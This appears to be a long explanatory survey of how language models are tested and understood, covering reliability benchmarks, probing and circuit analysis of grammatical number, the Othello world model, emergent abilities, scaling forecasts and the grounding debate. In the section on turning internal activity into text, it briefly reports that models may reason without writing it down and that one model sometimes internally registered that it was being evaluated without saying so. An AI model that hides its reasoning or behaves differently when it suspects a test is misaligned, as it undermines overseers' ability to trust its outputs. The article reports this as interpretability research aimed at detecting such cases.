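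In the study's automatic test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers. Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if their great-grandfathers were brothers, but then disagreed with its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such disagreement as a misunderstanding by either the answerer or the grader, and so estimate a failure rate of at least 0.62, on the same scale where guessing is 1. Counting this way is a further problem, because a person who slips once in working out a family tree may still understand what a cousin is. The study is good evidence that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, and weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts.

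### Getting easy questions right every time

A model that usually gets a question right may still fail on another attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts.

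The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of the families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual 86% is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. With four attempts, the same five models could solve every family, so their failures came more from inconsistency than from a lack of ability.

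Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions contain images. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The result is therefore more worrying for reading diagrams than for classifying letters.

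These questions are also unusually tricky, because Kelly and colleagues started each family with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. The failure rate on ordinary easy questions should therefore be lower. Memorisation is unlikely to have inflated the scores much, because 432 of the 544 questions are private.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

At the other extreme, some results appeared in no training text. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, had no proof until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

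The proof rules out the claim that models can only look up answers, because there was no answer to look up. It also rules out the claim that they can solve a problem only if their training data includes a solution to a close variant. A critic could still call the proof interpolation because its individual steps resemble known mathematics, but so do the steps of most proofs by people. If interpolation could also produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then saying that models only interpolate would give no reason to expect them to fail on any particular hard problem.

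The proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. Levent Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof doesn't rule out the claim that models are unreliable either. A mathematician needs to find a proof only once and can use a computer to reject faulty attempts, but a company that translates safety instructions needs a correct translation every time and has no such checker. The proof is also irrelevant to whether a particular model's score on an irony or entailment test comes from shortcuts.

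### When a failure misleads

Failures need the same scrutiny as successes, because a test can underestimate what a model can do. How well models count letters, often cited as a simple task they can't do, depends a lot on whether they may reason first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting test in which six models were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a lot of it.

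The format of a test can also cause a failure. In a false-belief test, the child or model must predict where a person will look for an object that someone else has moved. A child may fail because the question is confusing. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a base model may be unable to answer in the required form even though it gives the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

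A model's correct answer is sometimes marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. For 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would therefore score about 84%. A model that scored much higher would have to be giving some of the key's wrong answers, which would be a good reason to check whether its training data included the test.

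## Testing what a model represents internally

A model that gets every item right on an agreement test could still be relying on something other than the subject, such as a word that happens to appear with plural subjects. New test items can rule out such shortcuts one at a time. Researchers can also look inside the network for a state that represents "the subject is plural" and test whether the model's choice of verb depends on it.

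Engineers often call any internal pattern that correlates with a feature of the input a representation. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more. Millière and Buckner give two conditions on which most theories of representation agree:

- Information: the internal state reliably carries information about the feature.
- Use: later processing relies on that information, so changing the state changes the output in a way that makes sense.

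Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it, and few of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervened on the model to test whether it does.

A representation must also be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a nerve state in a frog that flies usually trigger but bees occasionally do too. If the state stood for whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. The usual answer is that it stands for what evolution selected it to detect. In a language model, training takes the place of evolution. It selects for states that track whether the subject is singular or plural, because tracking this lowers the loss.

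### Grammatical number from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" as plural when it predicts the verb. The test has five steps:

1. Train a probe (a simple classifier) to read the subject's number from the vector at "cabinet". That word is itself singular, so the probe can only succeed if information about "keys" has reached it.
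2. Check that the probe hasn't simply learned the task itself.
3. Erase the information from the vector and let the rest of the network run as usual. The model should now have trouble choosing between "is" and "are".
4. Flip the information from plural to singular. The model should now prefer "is".
5. Look at the model's mistakes, and test whether they come from a wrong value in the vector.

For the second step, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks. The researcher gives each noun an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "key" and 0 for "dog", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels played no part in the model's training, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them. A probe's score of 97% on number would be weak evidence about the model if the probe also scored 95% on the arbitrary labels, but much stronger evidence if it scored 60% on them.

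Erasing and flipping are simple geometry. A linear probe multiplies the vector r by its weights θ to get a score, and a positive score means plural. Subtracting the part of r that lies along θ sets the score to zero, and subtracting it twice reverses the score:

erased r = r − (θ·r / θ·θ) θ

flipped r = r − 2 (θ·r / θ·θ) θ

Here is an invented example with θ = (0.6, 0.8):

| State | Vector | Score | Probe's probability of "plural" |
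|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Erased | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flipped | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 0.12 |

In a real model, one round of erasing is rarely enough, because other directions in the vector may also contain the number. Researchers therefore train a new probe on what is left, erase again, and repeat until no linear probe can predict the number.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, studied how BERT represents number in sentences from Wikipedia. They hid the verb and compared the probabilities BERT gave to its singular and plural forms. A probe could read the number almost perfectly at the subject noun in every layer. At the hidden verb, the probe could not read the number at the start but could read it nearly perfectly by the middle layers, so the information must have moved there from elsewhere in the sentence.

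Erasing grammatical number lowered BERT's accuracy, which shows that BERT uses it. Erasing it at the noun lowered accuracy only up to the eighth of BERT's 12 layers, and erasing it at the verb did so only after the ninth. By then the information had apparently moved from the noun to the verb, mostly through other words. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10%, but when they stopped every word from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40%.

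BERT also stores number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from a noun, or the noun directions from a verb, did almost no harm. A researcher who trained a probe on verbs and applied it to nouns might wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use the number of nouns.

The last step is to test whether an error comes from what the model has stored. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". It may have stored the wrong number for the subject, or it may have stored the right one and made the mistake later. If the probe reads "plural", and shifting the vector to "singular" makes the model choose "is", then the stored value probably caused the error. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to correct the internal states of a recurrent network, which improved the network's accuracy on agreement. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats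 such an improvement as evidence that an internal state can misrepresent something, which a state that merely correlates with it cannot do.

### One direction for English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, looked for the components that handle subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They used activation patching, which involves running the model on two sentences that differ only in the subject's number, copying one component's output from the first run into the second, and checking whether the preferred verb changes.

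The attention head that mattered most writes the subject's number into the vector at the last word as a position along a single direction, with singular at one end and plural at the other. Neurons in the later feed-forward layers respond to this signal. One of them makes "are" and "were" more probable when its value is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" more probable when its value is negative.

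The same head had the same function in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found with English sentences to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. This made verbs after singular subjects plural, and subtracting the direction made plural verbs singular. The model's other likely continuations hardly changed, so the intervention mainly affected number. In a newer Gemma model of similar size, the English direction also weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb, but reversed it only for plural subjects.

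English and Spanish are closely related, and all these models come from one family. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They patched every head in turn and compared which heads mattered in each language. The important heads were similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject, but less similar between those languages and ones whose verbs stay the same, such as Swedish.

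English falls in between, since its present-tense verbs normally change only after subjects like "she". It resembled the first group more in cases like "she eats" than in cases like "I eat". The models therefore seem to share a grammatical operation that they use only where the language requires it. This fits the evidence from translation that some heads serve many languages. However, Gidi and colleagues used prompts that looked like grammar drills ("Conjugation of the verb … in present tense") and kept only the items the model got right, so the heads may matter less in ordinary sentences.

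### Circuits and sparse features

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the circuit for sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" in Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They measured the model's preference as a gap, G = ln P(is) − ln P(are), and tested each candidate circuit in two ways:

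necessity = (G − G with the circuit's activity set to its average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with activity copied from the "keys" sentence) / (G − G for the "keys" sentence)

Suppose the gap G is 3.5 after "The key to the cabinet" and −3.5 after "The keys to the cabinet". If averaging the circuit's activity in the "key" sentence reduces G to 0.7, the circuit's necessity is 2.8/3.5, or 80%. If replacing that activity with the circuit's activity from the "keys" sentence moves G to −1.4, its sufficiency is 4.9/7, or 70%.

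In the model with 1 billion weights, 18 of the roughly 131,000 neurons and one of the 128 attention heads carried most of the agreement signal. This circuit also worked for other types of sentence and for real examples from Wikipedia.

The model had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, but its mechanism kept changing. Two attention heads carried the subject's grammatical number early in training and a different head did so later, while the mechanism tended to involve fewer neurons over time. Testing only the model's answers would not have revealed these changes. Accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training, and the final errors came in sentences where the noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject.

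Eighteen neurons are easy to study if each has one job, but many neurons seem to have several. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts packs unrelated ones together. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them:

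vector ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

For any vector, nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are zero. The directions d are called sparse features, and researchers interpret them by looking at the texts in which they are active. Marks and colleagues (2025), cited by Yao and colleagues, used such features to find agreement circuits with fewer than 250 components in two small models.

The extra step may be unnecessary. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which circuits made of ordinary neurons were just as small. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, in models of up to trillions of weights. Cammarata attributes the apparent tangle in early image models mostly to design flaws and weak tools, and calls this whole view a working hypothesis.

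### Board positions, places and programs

It is harder to show that a model represents the things a text describes than to show that it represents a grammatical property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board and each move can change the colour of pieces already there.

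Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Probes could still read what was on each square from the model's vectors, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) later showed that linear probes were enough. When researchers flipped a square in the model's internal state, its next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. The model therefore both encoded the board state and used it to produce moves. Millière and Buckner accept this as a world model in a minimal sense, meaning an internal structure that mirrors the structure of its subject and that the system relies on.

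The rival explanation is that the model has a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each cover a few squares and sometimes conflict. One rule might be that if a player has just moved next to an opponent's piece, that piece has probably changed colour. Together, such rules would give the right board most of the time without any general procedure for updating it. Further studies of the model's internals support this account. The flipping experiments are still valid under it, because the rules could produce the states that the probes read, but it does mean that the board inside the model is less coherent than a real one. Millière and Buckner add that nobody has shown the model using its board to try out future moves, as a player planning ahead would.

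Researchers have made similar claims about places, dates and computer programs. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to read locations and dates from language models' vectors for names. Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a model on programs and used probes to look for information about what the programs do when they run.

A simpler explanation is possible here too. Texts about Lyon and Marseille share many words, so the vectors for nearby cities may be similar for the same reason that those for "coffee" and "tea" are. A probe could turn that similarity into coordinates even if the model never uses them as locations. A stronger test would shift a city's coordinates inside the model and check whether the model's answers about distances change to match.

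When probing for a program's results, the main risk is that the probe learns to run the program. If the vectors contain the commands "turn left" and "move", a sufficiently powerful probe can work out the result itself. One control is to invent a language in which "turn left" means "turn right", and train a new probe to predict the results under the invented meanings. If the new probe does as well as the original, both are probably working out the results themselves.

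### Features that don't help with the next token

It is puzzling that a model trained to predict the next move should represent the whole board, because many squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given position in a text:

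- Direct learning: the feature helps predict the very next token.
- Pre-caching: the feature helps predict a later token, whose position can draw on it through attention. In "The keys to the cabinet are", information about number at "to" hardly helps predict "the", but it may help with "are".
- Circuit sharing: the feature is useful at some other position, and because the model uses the same weights everywhere, it computes the feature here as well.

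Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model twice with the same data and starting weights. During the second run, they measured how much each of the three pushed the model towards its final representation of the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, so an interval that includes zero means no clear effect.

| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
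|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Squares that don't affect the next move still get a training signal, but not from direct learning, so probes read them less accurately than other squares, though better than chance. This explains an earlier finding that the model's internal representation of the board is especially unreliable when two different positions allow the same next moves.

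The three researchers also trained small language models on children's stories, and blocked pre-caching in some of them. Blocking it raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so the blocked models typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before, so simple syntax seems to come mainly from predicting the next word. Pre-caching mattered more for information about how far into the story a passage was.

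These results matter for testing the use condition because erasing a feature may affect the model's output only several words later. An unchanged next token therefore doesn't prove that the feature is unused.

### How the methods can mislead

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and they published the result as a warning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from AI research. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It is therefore useful to check a result by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model, as Griffiths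 and Musolesi did in their study of semantic roles.

A probe can also detect a feature other than the intended one. Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 study of probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect something like simple affirmative sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia.

**Unnatural states.** An intervention can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. In the invented example above, the erased vector has a score of exactly zero, so the subject is neither singular nor plural. If the model then picks the wrong verb, the cause may be the unusual vector rather than the missing number. Erasing a feature can also remove other information. Lasri and colleagues answer this objection with their cross-check, in which erasing the verb directions from nouns left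 accuracy almost unchanged. They also ran a control that removed random directions. Activation patching avoids part of the problem because it uses values from a real sentence, but mixing two runs may still create a state that no sentence would produce.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports on 75 agreement circuits extracted from five models. Each circuit kept at least 80.9% of its model's accuracy. Yet drawing a new sample of sentences changed the circuit about as much as switching between common and rare nouns did. A list of 18 neurons may therefore be one of several that would pass the same tests.

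A sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce a model's activity exactly, and what it leaves out can matter. In a 2024 forum comment, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that when the best autoencoders of the time replace the real activity in a single layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was a rough extrapolation, and the tools have changed since. But an explanation built from an autoencoder's features can be correct and still omit much of what the model does.

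### Turning internal activity into text

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain fully how its models work by breaking them down into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team reports that over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

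One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers who read only a model's outputs could miss problems. Researchers can inspect this internal activity by translating it into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an internal vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Leaving out important information makes the rebuilt vector less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed such cases with other methods.

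Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool called a "lens", which uses one linear calculation per layer to list the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. An improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

A readable description still needs the same tests as a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward their system only for rebuilding the vector, and nothing in the training directly requires the text to be true. Even an accurate description shows only that the vector contains the information. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher could change one detail in the description, rebuild the vector from the edited text, put it back into the model and see whether the answer changes to match.

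## Whether skills appear suddenly as models grow

Developers and safety researchers would like to know what a larger model will be able to do before they build it. Some results make this look hopeless. A GPT-3 model with about 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) recount in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Anyone who had tested only the two smaller models would have expected far less of the largest. Researchers call such skills emergent abilities, but they use the word "emergent" in at least four ways:

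- **Not trained for directly.** A model that learned only to predict text turns out to translate or do sums, although Millière and Buckner note that researchers can often trace such skills back to the training data.
- **Absent in small models and present in large ones.**
- **Unpredictable.** Results from smaller models do not reveal that the skill will appear, or at what size.
- **Reorganised.** In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if a few large-scale quantities are enough to describe and predict what a system of many parts does.

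A skill can improve smoothly as models grow even if nobody trained for it, and one that small models lack may still be easy to predict. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers covered by the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) use "emergent" for abilities that appear abruptly as models or their training data grow.

### The curves of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) popularized the idea in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. Three are below, where training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

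| Test | Near chance | Clearly above chance | Compute of the successful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, subtracting and multiplying two- and three-digit numbers | Smaller GPT-3 models | GPT-3, 13 billion weights | 2 × 10²² |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Models with about 10 billion weights or fewer | Models with 70 to 280 billion weights | 3 to 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models | PaLM, 540 billion weights | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

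GPT-3's developers suggested that it failed at Word in Context because it processes text only from left to right. PaLM, a larger model, could do the task even though it processes text the same way. A skill that the largest model of its day lacks may therefore appear with more training, without a different kind of model.

Wei and colleagues did not regard these thresholds as fixed. They expected better training data to lower them, for example.

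### Ten tokens that must all be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(whole answer right) = p^L

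For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.599 |

If the rows are four models of increasing size, accuracy per token rises by 0.3 between the smallest and the second, but the share of right answers rises by only about 0.1. Between the second model and the largest, accuracy per token rises by 0.15, and the share of right answers rises by almost 0.5. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the smallest model has a 91% chance of getting none right, so it seems to lack the skill completely. The formula is only an approximation because the errors in real answers are not independent.

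GPT-3's results fit this explanation. On four-digit addition, the share of fully correct answers jumped as models grew, but the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under two scores, exact match (as in the table) and multiple-choice accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which uses the probability of every option.

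Despite its title, the paper does not rule out emergent abilities, and it accepts that the best way to score a model depends on what people want from it. For someone who needs correct sums, the jump is real, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Wei and colleagues had themselves found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in models whose accuracy was still close to chance. They pointed out that this improvement doesn't show at what model size accuracy will start to rise.

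### Jumps that remain

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models' skills with their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same data, and ran 12 tests on copies saved during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. This helps explain why size alone is a poor guide to skill. For example, LLaMA with 13 billion weights beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU, after training on more tokens and better-filtered data.

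Scores on eight of the tests improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then rose gradually. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. At a loss of 2.2, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.11 (e^−2.2). The 2.2 threshold applies only to this tokenizer and this mixture of text.

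The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used smoother scores for the two sets of exam questions. One was the probability of the right answer, and the other was the Brier score:

Brier score = sum over all options of (target − probability)²

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the targets, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that gives 0.7 to an option chosen at random and 0.1 to each of the others averages 1.02. The second model could improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses. In the experiment, the Brier score did improve before the loss fell to 2.2, but it was no better than the score for uniform guessing. A smooth curve can therefore hide a real threshold, and this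 may have happened in some of the LaMDA results.

**Chance.** Most published curves show only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size on addition, varying only the random elements of training. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

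Suppose successful models score 90%, failed ones score 0%, and the share of models that succeed at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises evenly from 18% to 72%. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size could easily get scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and report a sudden jump.

The two groups also appeared under a continuous score based on the loss, so exact matching didn't produce them. There was also a real threshold, because successful models first appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most models succeeded.

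Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in grammar. They trained models to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions, using examples that fit both a rule based on sentence structure and one based on word order. On sentences where the rules give different answers, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they followed the word-order rule, which is wrong for English. The experiments used small models because training a large one dozens of times would cost too much.

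### Forecasting a skill before training

Developers can forecast the loss fairly well with a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller models:

loss ≈ e + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other terms are constants estimated from the smaller models. The loss falls towards e as both N and D grow.

Forecasting a particular skill is much harder. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in procedure also changed the results. On one set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used similar training data.

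On a multiple-choice test, a model can switch from the right answer to a wrong one even as the right option becomes more probable. This happens if the right option's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while a wrong option's rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the other options, the correlation stayed strong for only 40%. Forecasting scores on these tests therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

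Forecasting is hardest when all the small models score zero, because there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) deal with this by giving the models part of the solution, for example by adding a worked solution to the prompt with some of its words hidden. In one series of models, accuracy on GSM8K without hints stayed near zero up to about 10²² training operations. With half the words visible, models trained with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

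Extra help had much the same effect as extra training compute, so one formula can cover both. In its simplest form it is:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the training compute and H is the amount of help. The researchers fit the formula to small models with different amounts of help, then set H to zero and C to the large model's value. In their best forecast, a stronger model helped by influencing the choice of each token. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K accuracy of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. The actual accuracy was 25.9%, which an ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points. Across three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

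These were forecasts for models that already existed, and none of the tests was mainly about language. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model, and these may be hard to get for a skill that no model has yet. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend the curves of earlier training runs, but still calls reliable forecasts of skills a challenge.

### Emergence in complex systems

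Krakauer and colleagues object to calling a skill emergent merely because a score jumps or nobody expected it. In their main example of emergence, a physicist could in principle follow the position and momentum of every molecule in a fluid, but can predict its flow from a few quantities such as pressure and total mass. These quantities make the molecular details unnecessary, and nothing about them has to appear suddenly. A jump can also happen without emergence, as when a computer program does nothing useful until someone writes its last loop and then works perfectly.

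They also distinguish between systems in which simple parts, such as molecules, produce complex behaviour and systems that take in complex structure from outside. Language models belong to the second kind, so a surprising skill may reflect the training text. To show emergence, researchers would have to find a simpler description of the network's workings that explains and predicts the skill. Signs of such a description include compressed representations, a small set of reusable internal features, and success on very different tasks.

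By this standard, the single direction that represents the subject's number in Gemma is better evidence than a jump in a score, because it lets a researcher predict and change the model's choice of verb without following every weight. However, Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for emergence in language models incomplete, even for the Othello model's internal representation of the board. A developer who can't forecast a dangerous skill also has the same problem whether or not the skill meets their definition of emergence.

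### How to test a claim of sudden appearance

Suppose a developer reports that its largest model can suddenly do something its smaller models can't. Four checks would help to show what happened:

1. **Use several scores.** Score the same answers by exact match, by the share of tokens that are right, and by the probability of the right answer. Compare each result with what guessing would give, and use enough questions to detect a very low success rate.
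2. **Test enough model sizes.** GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion weights, so its addition scores can't show whether accuracy rose steadily or all at once in that range. The models should also share the same training data and be well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found no scaling law in their small models when they tried only four combinations of training settings for each size. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.
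3. **Repeat the training.** Train several models of each size with different random starting weights, and report how many succeed as well as the average score. If this costs too much for the largest models, do it for the smaller ones.
4. **Test checkpoints within one run.** Copies saved during training provide many measurements from a single model, and plotting their scores against the loss shows whether there is a threshold. Induction heads formed abruptly in this way, and the model that Körner and colleagues trained copied words before it could translate them. If a score jumps between two checkpoints, researchers can compare the network before and after the jump to find out what changed inside it.

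## Whether any of this amounts to understanding

In a 2022 survey reported in *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers in language technology split about evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Better test scores alone can't settle this, because people define understanding differently and a model may meet one definition but not another. Some definitions require a connection between words and things, some require an intention to communicate, some require the right relations among concepts, and some require only the right behaviour.

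### The grounding problem and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition would lead to more characters the learner couldn't read. The dictionary lacks grounding, a connection between words and the things in the world they refer to. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the learner.

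Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, built an argument on this problem. They separate the form of an expression, such as the letters in "Open the window!", from the speaker's communicative intent, here that the listener should open a particular window. Meaning is the relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, so M consists of pairs (e, i) in which people can use e to convey i. To understand e is to work out i. The argument then has four steps:

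1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A model's training text contains only the expressions.
3. A learner that has only the expressions can't work out what they relate to.
4. Therefore a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only write something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help.

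The bear example is the weaker part of the story, because the octopus has overheard only two people, while a model's training text contains plenty about bears, sticks and weapons. When Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but models have improved a great deal since. Millière and Buckner report that they now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The coconut example is harder to dismiss, because an octopus that has only read about coconuts may not be able to pick one out from a row of objects.

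Bender and Koller reply that more text would not help even with conversation, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Their argument assumes that a system without access to meaning can only memorise replies. But a network can also learn general procedures, since induction heads continue sequences that never occurred in training.

Translation is another difficulty for the argument. Bender and Koller accept that a system trained on separate texts in two languages would seem to undermine their conclusion if it translated as well as one trained on actual translations. They reply that accurate translation may not require understanding. But then no translation score could be evidence against their conclusion, and the dispute is about the definition in step 1.

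### Stochastic parrots

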